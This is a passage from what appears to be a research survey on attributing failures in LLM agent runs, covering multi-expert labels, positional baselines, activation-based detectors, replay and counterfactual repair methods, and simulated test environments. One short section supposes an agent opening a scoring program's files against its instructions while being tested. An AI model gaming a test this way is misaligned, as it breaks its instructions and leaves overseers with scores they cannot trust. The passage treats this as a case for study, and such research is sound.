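*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim et al., 2026) dropped the requirement of a single right answer. Three hired experts independently labelled 289 failed runs. For every step, each expert decided whether it had contributed to the failure and, if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done. The experts received no instructions on what a good strategy would look like.

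The three experts often marked different steps. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different but reasonable ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a method by how well its own ranking matches. If $g_i$ is the share of experts who marked the step that the method puts in place $i$, the method earns

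$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and its final score, nDCG, is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose all three experts marked step 2 of a refund run, two marked step 4 and one marked step 6. A method that ranks them 4, 2, 6 earns 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.17 = 1.46. The best order would earn 1.59, so the score is 0.92. A benchmark with step 2 as its only correct answer would have given the method nothing for its first choice.

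When this score gives extra weight to steps with more marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at finding failures than earlier benchmarks suggested, and that the poor results came from assuming a single cause. These conclusions go further than the evidence, because their score gives partial credit and so is not comparable with exact accuracy, and because they used newer models and combined three attempts per run. Random ranking is also an easy baseline to beat, as Who&When's labels show.

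Annotators may also have disagreed because some were stricter than others. Someone who marks every inefficiency will often be the only one to mark a step. Shared instructions seem to help. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators practised on examples with reference labels before they looked for the earliest step worth repairing. All three chose the same step in 73.9 per cent of cases, although their kappa for the main type of failure was only 0.62. The two studies used different runs, so the comparison is rough. Instructions can also lead annotators to agree on a wrong answer, for example if they have all learned to mark the first visible error even when it did no harm.

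*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges also disagreed on the detailed cause of failures, even when they received identical inputs and definitions. A benchmark could use the experts' disagreement by keeping each label as a separate hypothesis. The experts' descriptions of what the agent should have done are especially useful for this, because each specifies a correction that someone could try.

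### A rule that reads nothing

A method can also match labels without analysing what happened in the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step. On three sets of failures by customer-service agents, the rule matched the labels 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time.

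The runs come from SILENT-Bench, which Naagarajan and Streif built on τ-bench, a simulated airline and shop. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, so a program can look for the decisive step, after which the run can no longer succeed. The program replays the agent's changes to the database and checks after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Refunding the March kettle, for example, is a decisive step because no correct action afterwards can produce that state. If the refund agent only looks up the order and hands the customer to a human colleague, the program finds no decisive step, because the agent hasn't changed the database.

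Naagarajan and Streif call the second kind of failure an *omission*. In their largest set of runs, they found a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent). The other 530 were omissions, which the benchmark labels at the point where the agent gave up, normally the end of the run. The last-step rule therefore succeeds largely because of how the labels were defined. Some runs also consisted of a single action, so every rule was bound to be right on them.

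The 11.1 per cent counts only actions that made success impossible, so the other failures may still have had a cause. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, handing over the customer could be the decisive error, since replacing it with the correct refund would have made the run succeed. Several earlier steps might qualify too, because the agent could have issued the refund at any of them. Replay shows that success was still possible, but only continuing the run can show whether this agent would have achieved it.

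The share also varies widely. With the same agent, it was 36.4 per cent on the airline tasks and 2.3 per cent on the retail tasks. On telephone-support tasks in the newer τ²-bench, where the agent was GPT-4.1, it was 87.4 per cent. For a coding agent, it was 7.6 per cent or 52.4 per cent, depending on the criterion for recoverability. Under the stricter criterion, a failure remained recoverable only if the program passed its tests after the reference repair was applied. Under the looser one, the repair only had to fit the changed code.

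The stricter reading gave the lower figure, which is puzzling because a harder test of recovery should classify more failures as unrecoverable. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is a reliable estimate for coding agents.

### Correcting for position

To separate skill from the position of the labels, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content of the run. If $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the accuracy of a method $f$, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of three rules (always first, always middle, always last), the *positional lift* is

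$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

In an invented example, the refund agent fails in ten runs of five steps each. The label is on the last step in seven runs, on the middle step in two and on the first step in one. A judge that finds the labelled step in six runs has an accuracy of 60 per cent, but always naming the last step gives 70 per cent, so the judge's lift is −10 points. If the labels were spread evenly, with two on each step, always naming the same step would score 20 per cent, and a judge with 60 per cent accuracy would have a lift of +40 points.

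The table applies the correction to SILENT-Bench and Who&When. For SILENT-Bench, it shows a method that picks the step with the most unusual activations on the Llama runs, and a language-model judge on the Qwen runs. Neither was given the benchmark's rule for labelling runs in which the agent gives up. For Who&When, it shows the best published result that Naagarajan and Streif list, from the RAFFLES and CHIEF systems.

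| Failed runs | Best positional rule | Method | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Llama 8B | Last, 96% | 12% | −85 (from unrounded figures) |
| Airline, Llama 8B | Last, 88% | 53% | −35 |
| Airline, Llama 70B | Last, 67% | 31% | −36 |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | Last, 15% | 32% | +17 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | First, 16% | 52% (RAFFLES) | +36 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Last, 12% | 29% (CHIEF) | +17 |

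The Qwen agent more often made harmful changes instead of giving up, so the last-step rule did badly on its runs. The 17-point lift on those runs was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On failures with a decisive step that replay could verify, the positional rules did no better than random guessing (44.2 per cent against 42.5 per cent). That comparison covered only 38 failures.

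Who&When's original results look weaker after the correction. Its best score on the hand-crafted runs is lower than the score from always naming the last step. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o was when given the task's correct answer. RAFFLES and CHIEF still clearly outperform the three basic rules.

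A negative lift can also mean that the method and the labels define the cause differently. Naagarajan and Streif told one judge, Mistral 24B, that when an agent gives up, the label marks the point where it gives up. The judge's accuracy on the Llama 8B airline runs rose from 41 to 85 per cent. Before that, it had mostly chosen early steps, which may have been reasonable under a different definition of the cause. Benchmark designers therefore have to state their labelling rule and report how the positional rules score under it.

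### Detecting failures from activations

SILENT-Bench also tests whether a model's activations reveal that a run has failed. The detector needs examples of successful runs but no labelled failures. At each step $t$ it takes the activations $h_t$ from the last layer, just before the agent acts, and measures how unusual they are:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

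Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each of the $d$ dimensions across the successful runs. A typical step scores about 1. The run's score is its highest $z_t$, because one abnormal step is enough to make a run suspicious.

Naagarajan and Streif compared this score with simpler signals on 660 runs by Llama 8B, 64 of which succeeded. The text embedding signal in the table represents a transcript's meaning as a list of numbers and measures its distance from successful transcripts.

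| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The activations did best overall, but on the airline tasks they were barely better than counting steps. Adjusting for transcript length lowered their AUROC to 0.679. On failures without any tool error, which are the hardest to notice, it was 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), only slightly better than guessing.

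The text embedding scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did, while the activation score changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. A benchmark that compares internal methods with text-based ones should therefore use more than one model to play the customer, because an apparent advantage for activations may come from the choice of simulator.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculated the share of alerts that are real failures for a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors and is set to flag 10 per cent of successful runs. The share is only a quarter if 5 per cent of runs fail, and it falls to 6 per cent if 1 per cent of runs fail.

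Detecting a failure also doesn't explain it. Naagarajan and Streif trained 18 sparse dictionaries, a technique much like sparse autoencoders, to look for features that are active when an agent fails and inactive when it succeeds. They found almost none, and the few they found separated the runs no better than random directions. The signal seems to be spread over many directions, so a researcher can use a high score to choose which run to examine, but not which component to test.

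### From a label to a cause

Some explanations of a failure name the agent's motive, which is harder to check than the step where the agent failed. Suppose an agent taking a test opens the scoring program's files, although its instructions forbid this. Its notes mention the scoring rules several times but never the answers.

An investigator might conclude that the agent wanted to understand the scorer, not copy the answers. The log can show which files the agent opened and what it wrote about its aims, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

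Researchers could test the two motives in a simulation by telling the agent exactly how the scorer works. This should make the agent less likely to open the files if its main aim was to understand the scorer, and should have less effect if its aim was to get the answers. A drop in file opening would show that this information influences the behaviour, but not which computations inside the model respond to it.

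The same applies to labels on ordinary failures. Researchers can use these labels to establish that an agent misread a tool's output, sort failures by type, and suggest which step to examine. To show that correcting that step would have made the run succeed, they have to correct it and continue the run. Even a confirmed step doesn't provide ground truth about attention heads or features, because two explanations can name the same step and give completely different accounts of what happened inside the model.

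## Failure causes established by re-running the agent

Researchers can test whether a mistake labelled in a transcript caused the failure by returning the run to an earlier point, correcting the suspected mistake and letting the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds much more often than it would have without the correction, the correction made the difference. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank such tests highest among the kinds of evidence about what each step contributes to an outcome. They rank evidence that the agent used a piece of information lower, because it does not show that using the information changed the result.

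### Restore, change, continue

Suppose the refund agent lists the orders at step 2, settles on the March kettle at step 3 and refunds it at step 4. An executed counterfactual for step 3 works as follows:

1. Restore the database, the payment system and the agent's prompt to their state just before step 3.
2. Change one thing, here by replacing the choice of the March order with the May order.
3. Let the same model, with the same scaffold and settings, continue without further help.
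4. Check whether the database ends in the right state.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several times, because the agent samples its actions, and compare the success rate with that of continuations in which nothing changed.

The comparison depends on accurate restoration, but Liu and Li warn that hidden state or irreversible operations can make exact restoration impossible.

A researcher can also change a step without substituting a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones, and defines five changes a researcher can make at a step. The table gives examples for the refund agent.

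| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the action again | The agent chooses an order a second time | Whether the outcome hung on this draw |
| Force an action | The researcher chooses the May order | Whether a different decision would have helped |
| Replace a tool's result | The database lists the newest order first | Whether this input led to the failure |
| Edit the history | The researcher deletes an old memo from the prompt | Whether earlier text led to the failure |
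| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step | Whether the failure depends on the model |

Resampling an action and forcing a better one can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a step caused the failure. If the agent would choose the March kettle every time, resampling never changes the outcome, so the step looks harmless. Forcing the agent to choose the May order would show that the choice mattered, but the researcher has to know which action is better. To test for a failure trigger, researchers replace a tool result or edit the history.

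### Counting any repair that works

The simplest way to score a step is to ask whether any replacement rescues the run. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write $K$ lightly edited versions of each step $s_i$ in a failed run $\tau$. The *causal responsibility score* of the step is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} \mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal{V}(\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]) = 1\big]$$

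where $\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]$ is the run with the $k$-th replacement and everything after it recomputed, and $\mathcal{V} = 1$ means that the result is correct. The researchers set $K$ to 3, so one success in three attempts gives the step full responsibility. If several replacements work, they keep the one with the smallest edit.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) across school arithmetic, Python programming, web search and medical browsing. In the main protocol, the researchers re-ran only the Python programs and used a language model to predict the outcome of the other repairs, so many of the reported repairs were not tested by execution. They checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks and found 90.9 and 86.2 per cent correct.

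The model that wrote the replacements also saw the reference answer, but was told not to use it directly. Without the reference answer, results fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search benchmark and by 6 on medical browsing, but rose slightly on Python. This matters for attribution because a replacement that contains the answer can make a run succeed from almost any step. If the new text at step 1 were "the broken kettle is order 5", step 1 would score 1 whether or not the agent had made a mistake there.

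A harmless step can also count as responsible by chance. Suppose the agent recovers 30 per cent of the time after any rewording of a harmless step. With three attempts, the step has a probability of $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$ of scoring 1, so about two thirds of the harmless steps in the run would count as responsible.

### Subtracting a placebo replay

How often agents recover by chance varies widely. In the data of *Repair or Resample?*, unguided reruns repaired 6.9 per cent of failures, but other agents and tasks can have far higher rates. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore measure the rate at the step in question and subtract it. They call the control a *paired placebo*. It restores the same state, executes the agent's own original action, and lets the agent continue with new random draws. Suppose the agent succeeds in $s_{\text{new}}$ of $k$ continuations after the proposed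 correction, and in $s_{\text{placebo}}$ of $k$ continuations after its own action. The *causal repair* of the correction, in percentage points, is

$$100 \times \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{placebo}}}{k}$$

Canale and Soulis set $k$ to 5.

One failed run in ReplayRCA had 44 steps. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Two of the models that Canale and Soulis tested proposed a new email at step 43. The agent succeeded in four of five continuations with the new email and in one of five with its own, so the causal repair was 80 − 20 = +60 points. Seven other models proposed emails that worked all five times, and they scored +80. One model changed a refund at step 42 instead. No continuation succeeded with that change, compared with three of five under the placebo, so the model scored −60.

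The placebo's success rate was 60 per cent at step 42 and 20 per cent at step 43, but with only five continuations at each step, this difference could easily be chance. Five continuations are enough when results are averaged over many runs, but a benchmark that needs a reliable cause for each failure would have to run more.

### Repairs in a simulated back office

For these tests, Canale and Soulis built *OpsWorld*, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, tickets, policy documents and three warehouses. Agents use 15 tools to compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls or record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy beside the current one, or an innocuously titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent for refunds, so no model has to judge the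 outcome.

The researchers kept only failures that recurred, requiring the agent to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restored each failed run to the point before its first irreversible action and replayed that action five times, keeping the run only if at most one continuation succeeded. They kept 62 of the 78 candidate runs, and those 62 had 66 steps on average.

Thirteen models each read the 62 transcripts, knowing that the runs had failed but not why, and named one step and one replacement action. They could not give the agent advice, because the researchers discarded or shortened the free text in the replacement. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3, but scored +47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 comparisons between pairs of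 models remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Five of the runs were never repaired by any model.

GPT-6 Luna had a higher success rate than Claude Opus 5.5 (48.7 against 45.5 per cent), but a lower score once the placebo success rate was subtracted (+37.1 against +42.9), because it had more often chosen steps from which the agent recovered anyway. When Canale and Soulis ran the placebo at random steps, replaying the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. This is surprisingly high compared with the 0 to 19 per cent at the steps the models chose, which varied with the position in the run. Restarting earlier gives the agent more decisions to make again, which may explain part of the gap.

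The last-step rule, which matched most of the labels on customer-service failures, did much worse here. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step of every run, while still letting it choose the action, its causal repair fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. But when models chose the last step themselves, they repaired 90 per cent of the failures. These were typically runs missing a single final action.

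Agreement with other models was also a poor predictor of causal repair. In 87 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was 0.43.

These results come from a narrow set of failures. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 runs. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger model, they found only three recurring ones in 210 first attempts, and none passed the replay check. It is not known whether the failures of more capable agents are as easy to repair as these.

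### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In ReplayRCA's second track, a model supervises the agent during the run. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor sees the run so far and either lets the action proceed or replaces it. It can replace only one action per run and does not know whether the run will fail. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures to measure false alarms.

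Four models took part in both tracks. GPT-6.1 Sol had a causal repair of +45.2 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards and +30.6 when it supervised the same runs, a gap of 14.5 points before rounding (p = 0.002). The other three showed no significant difference, so this may be a weakness of one model. The smaller choice of steps open to a supervisor does not fully explain the gap, because in 90 per cent of its valid diagnoses GPT-6.1 Sol named a step at which it could also have intervened as a supervisor.

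This supervisor seems to have intervened too early. In 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a document, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake. A benchmark that scores explanations only after a run has ended would not detect this difference, so testing prevention requires a separate live test.

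### Repair points and origins

A correction can make a failed run succeed without fixing the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 can make the run succeed, and so can making it issue the right refund at step 40. Their score accepts both corrections because, they argue, an operator wants one that works. They acknowledge that a study of why agents fail would also need labels for the cause.

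A repair can succeed because the model that proposed it did the agent's work. If the model calculates the right refund itself, the success shows that it understood the task, but not that it understood why the agent got the amount wrong. Forcing the agent to read a document gives better evidence about the cause, because the agent still has to reach the right answer itself. In OpsWorld's most difficult level, some of the information is in images. Models repaired failures at this level more easily when the agent had never opened an image (+50.2 points on average) than when it had (+27.6). This may be because agents in the first group lacked information and agents in the second misused it, but the tasks in the two groups also differed.

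One way to pin down an origin is to take the earliest step that works. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define the root cause of a run with $T$ steps as

$$t^* = \min\{t \in \{1, \ldots, T\} : \text{correcting step } t \text{ and re-executing the rest gives success}\}$$

This improves on Who&When's formula, which also corrects the later steps. The refund agent's misspelt search would no longer count as decisive, because the run would probably still end in the wrong refund if only the search were corrected.

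But the definition works only if the agent made an error at step $t$. Otherwise a researcher could replace a harmless first step with "read the refund policy", make the run succeed, and conclude that the first step caused the failure. A benchmark could limit this by separating changes that correct an action from changes that add information, and by requiring evidence that the original action was wrong when the agent took it.

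### Where the chance of success falls

An alternative to proposing a correction is to measure how the agent's own prospects change during the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restore a failed run to many different points and let the agent continue from each one. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $B$ the maximum number of steps, the *prefix value* is

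$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{same agent},\ B - t \text{ steps left}]$$

The drop in value at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, and its share of the total loss is $\rho_t = \Delta_t / V(h_0)$. In a failed run the final value is 0, so the shares add up to 1. The values in this example are invented.

| Step | Refund agent's action | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share |
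|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.60 | – | – |
| 1 | Searches for the customer | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens only the March order | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Reads the complaint again | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Refunds the March kettle | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Step 3 has a negative share because it made recovery slightly more likely. The chance of recovery drops most at step 4, but half the loss had already occurred at step 2. A benchmark that allows only one correct step would have to leave out step 2 or step 4.

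Shen and colleagues applied the method to coding agents that fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They ran their main agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 tasks. For failed runs on tasks that the agent solved two to six times, they estimated the values with an average of 331 continuations per run. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when the agent searched the code and turned to the wrong class, a step that looks unremarkable in a transcript.

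The researchers then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. Of the 188 answers, 162 marked a step and 26 were "no mistake". At 107 of the marked steps (66 per cent), the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. Forty-three of the marked steps came after the point of no return, where the researchers could already be confident that the chance of success was below 15 per cent. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the decisive step, the one with the largest measured drop. Results were similar for a second, weaker agent, whose chance of success did not drop at 63 per cent of the marked steps.

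A human annotator did not clearly do better, since the chance of success did not drop at five of the ten steps that the researchers could check. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. This suggests that judges are sensitive to actions that look wrong, whether or not those actions lower the agent's chance of success.

The comparison with the decisive step is weaker evidence against the judges than it appears, because the reference is uncertain too. In simulations based on the measured values, the full procedure located the largest drop exactly in only 28 per cent of cases. The 66 per cent finding is firmer, since the researchers measured the value directly before and after each marked step. But they used as few as 16 continuations on each side. When the chance of success is near one half, the standard error of the difference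 is then about 0.18, so they could easily miss a real drop of 0.05. The best judges also did better than chance. The steps around their marks accounted for 16 per cent of the loss, compared with 4 per cent for those around a random step.

In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for half of the total drop. Shen and colleagues call this *erosion*, as opposed to a *cliff*. It is a mistake to ask for one decisive step in eroding runs, and an answer key would have to give each step a share. Some of the late losses also reflect having fewer steps left. When the researchers restored the full step limit for ten runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them.

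The values were useful even without an exact decisive step. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the task once a fresh start looked clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge marked would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. When they actually restarted 30 runs, the agent succeeded 39 per cent of the time, less than the predicted 45 per cent but more than the 26 per cent expected from continuing.

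Prefix values can't explain a failure that happens every time. If the refund agent always refunds the first kettle on the list, its chance of success is 0 from the start and never drops. Of the 150 coding tasks, the main agent failed 28 in all eight runs, so the method can't find a drop in those. ReplayRCA instead selects failures from which the agent rarely recovers by itself, and repairs them with an action from another model. A benchmark would need both methods to cover occasional and systematic failures.

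### Steps that interact

Both methods change the run from one point onwards, which makes it hard to divide responsibility among several steps. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* illustrates this difficulty with a contrast similar to a prefix value. For each step $k$, the program keeps the earlier actions, resamples the action at $k$ and lets the run continue. The step's effect is how much the probability of failure falls compared with the observed run.

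This contrast tends to attribute the failure to early steps that did nothing wrong. If the refund agent draws its first search again, it also draws its later choice of kettle again and may choose correctly, so the search appears to have caused the failure. Shah addresses this with the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval above zero. Drawing later steps again no longer rescues the run. With too few continuations, the last real effect may not be statistically detectable, and the rule will then select an earlier step.

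The rule also names only one step. To share responsibility, Shah uses the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in set $S$ keep their original actions and the agent draws all the others again. For a run with $n$ steps in the set $N$, the share of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

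It is the average increase in the probability of failure from holding step $i$ fixed, over all possible orders of fixing the steps one by one.

Shah tested the method on an artificial run of three steps that fails only if the first two both go wrong. The figures imply that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent draws it again, which gives these probabilities of failure:

| Steps that keep their original, wrong action | Probability of failure |
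|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing the first step before the second raises the probability by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and fixing it after the second raises the probability by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The first step's share is the average, 0.455, and the second step has the same share by symmetry. Fixing the third step changes nothing, so its share is 0. Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which added up to 0.909, very close to the true total of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

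The simple contrast gives a different answer. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step has an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure by only 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step.

Redundant causes reverse the pattern. Suppose an error at either step is enough to make the run fail, just as either an old memo or earlier refusals could lead the refund agent to refuse. Each step again goes wrong with probability 0.3. In a run where both went wrong, correcting only the second step has no effect, because the first still causes the failure. Drawing both again lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.51. The point-of-commitment rule would now name the first step, while the Shapley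 shares would be about 0.245 each. Even with a placebo, correcting the second step would have a causal repair of zero, although that step is enough to cause the failure by itself. Correcting the first step would have a causal repair of +70 points, because the agent then draws the second step again and gets it right 70 per cent of the time.

A run of 20 steps has more than a million sets $S$, so Shah estimates the Shapley shares from a sample of them. Some sets produce runs whose steps don't fit together. For example, if the agent resamples its search and finds a different customer but keeps its original refund at step 4, it refunds an order that it never looked at in the new run. This resembles the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found in circuits, where a component receives inputs that the intact model would not produce. Shah validated the method only on artificial runs with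 known causes, so it is unclear how much such sets distort the shares in a real agent.

### The same run with the same luck

Continuing a run with new random draws answers the question of how often the agent would succeed after a correction. Someone who asks why this particular run failed may want to know what would have happened with the same luck. An older line of research on sequential decisions makes that question precise by writing each random choice as a fixed rule plus a noise term. In the form proposed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), the outcome is

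$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log P(Y = j \mid x) + g_j\}$$

where $x$ is the situation and each $g_j$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the largest sum reproduces the original probabilities. To calculate a counterfactual, the researcher infers which values of $g$ are consistent with the outcome that occurred, keeps them, and changes $x$.

Suppose the refund agent chose the March kettle, which had a probability of 0.6, and that listing the newest order first would have lowered this probability to 0.3. If the agent were re-run with the corrected list and new random noise, it would choose the May kettle 70 per cent of the time. But its original choice is evidence that the noise in that run favoured March. With that noise held fixed, the model gives a probability of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 that the agent would have chosen March again, so the correction would have rescued this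 particular run with a probability of 50 per cent.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2021) uses this model to find counterfactual explanations for sequences of dependent actions, including sequences in data from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses it to attribute responsibility among several decision-makers who each see only part of the situation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) continues that work with the same noise model.

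The main objection is that the data cannot confirm the noise model. Another rule could produce the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 but use unrelated noise in the two situations, and then the answer would be 70 per cent. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the model they chose. For a language model, a researcher could in principle reuse the noise by fixing how the software draws each token. But once two continuations contain different text, it is unclear which draws correspond, and Shah leaves the problem open for this reason. A benchmark should therefore score success rates over new draws, which are measurable, rather than what would have happened in one run.

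### Errors injected into successful runs

Researchers can also do the reverse and break a run that worked. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both replay and injected faults to label training data. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) injects faults on a much larger scale. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error at one step and lets the run continue. According to Jin and colleagues, the new run is kept only if it fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks, some of them with images or video. According to *CatchBench* (2026), each failed run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of failure.

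This is stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, because the researchers know which step they changed and that the run had succeeded without the change. But the filter can still accept harmless errors if it relies on one continuation. For example, if the agent fails 30 per cent of the time from a given point anyway, three in ten harmless errors injected there would pass the filter and appear in the answer key as the cause. Replaying the original action several times, as in ReplayRCA, would show how often the agent fails without the injected error.

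Injected errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which trains models to attribute failures, leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because performance on them is nearly saturated. These runs most resemble the failures of one agent in a changing environment. Every run has a single planted cause, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how well a method handles erosion or two errors that cause a failure only in combination.

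When researchers insert an error into a run, the agent's ordinary computations do not explain why the error occurred. Such a run could test whether a mechanistic explanation traces how the agent reacted to the error, for example why it trusted a false order number at the next step. It can't test an explanation of why agents make that error themselves.

### A step or an input, not a mechanism

All these methods treat the model as a black box. When a researcher forces the refund agent to choose the May kettle, the forced action replaces whatever the model computed at that step. The run's success shows that the choice mattered, but not how the model made it.

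A researcher can learn more by changing an input. If the agent usually refunds the right kettle when the newest order is listed first, the list is a confirmed trigger. The two prompts also form the matched pair that activation patching requires, so the researcher can then test which components carry the effect.

Comparing a failed continuation with a successful one from the same restored step has limited use. Until the first token at which they differ, the model has processed the same text in both runs, so its activations are the same apart from small numerical differences. A circuit can explain why the March kettle had a probability of 0.6, but not why one run sampled it and the other sampled the May kettle. An answer key for mechanistic explanations should therefore record how the probability of each action changes with the input, as well as which action led to the failure.

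## Environments and trajectory samples for a fair test

Executed counterfactuals and activation patching both need runs that differ in only one controlled way, which researchers can produce only in some environments. Whether the results apply to an agent's usual failures depends on which runs the researchers choose.

### What an environment has to allow

To study the refund for the wrong kettle, researchers need five things:

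- The shop's database gives the same answer to the same query every time.
- They can return the shop to its state before any step.
- A program, not a model judge, checks whether the agent refunded the right kettle.
- They can create new customers and orders, because a model may have learned the published ones.
- They can read the activations of the model that runs the agent.

Recorded answers can replace a deterministic database only for queries the original agent made. If that agent never opened the May order, the recording has no answer for a corrected agent that opens it.

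The table compares live websites with two simulators on the first four points. AppWorld is a simulated set of apps with 457 functions that a coding agent can call.

| Requirement | Live websites | τ-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable responses | No, pages change between visits | Yes for the database, but a language model plays the customer | Yes, in a small test |
| Restorable state | No | Yes for the database, by repeating the agent's changes on a fresh copy | Yes, in a small test |
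| Outcome check by program | For single actions, but not for the site's own records | Yes, from the final database | Yes, from the final state |
| Fresh instances | Plenty, but nobody controls how they differ | Designers can write new records and tasks | Designers can write new records and tasks |

Access to activations depends on the model, not the environment. Aghzal and colleagues recorded activations on live websites, and Naagarajan and Streif did so at every turn on τ-bench. But on the live websites, valid and invalid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so Aghzal and colleagues had no matched pairs for patching. Live sites are more realistic, though, so one compromise would be to collect failures there and rebuild the common ones in a simulator.

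The AppWorld results come from Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They started ten tasks five times each, and each task's five starting states were identical. They also restored five copies of a saved state in each of five tasks, and all 25 copies matched. Their first restore method, copying the saved database files back, had failed without an error message because the running program kept using the old databases in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. They did not test AppWorld's own functions for saving and loading.

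### Four ways to change an agent's history

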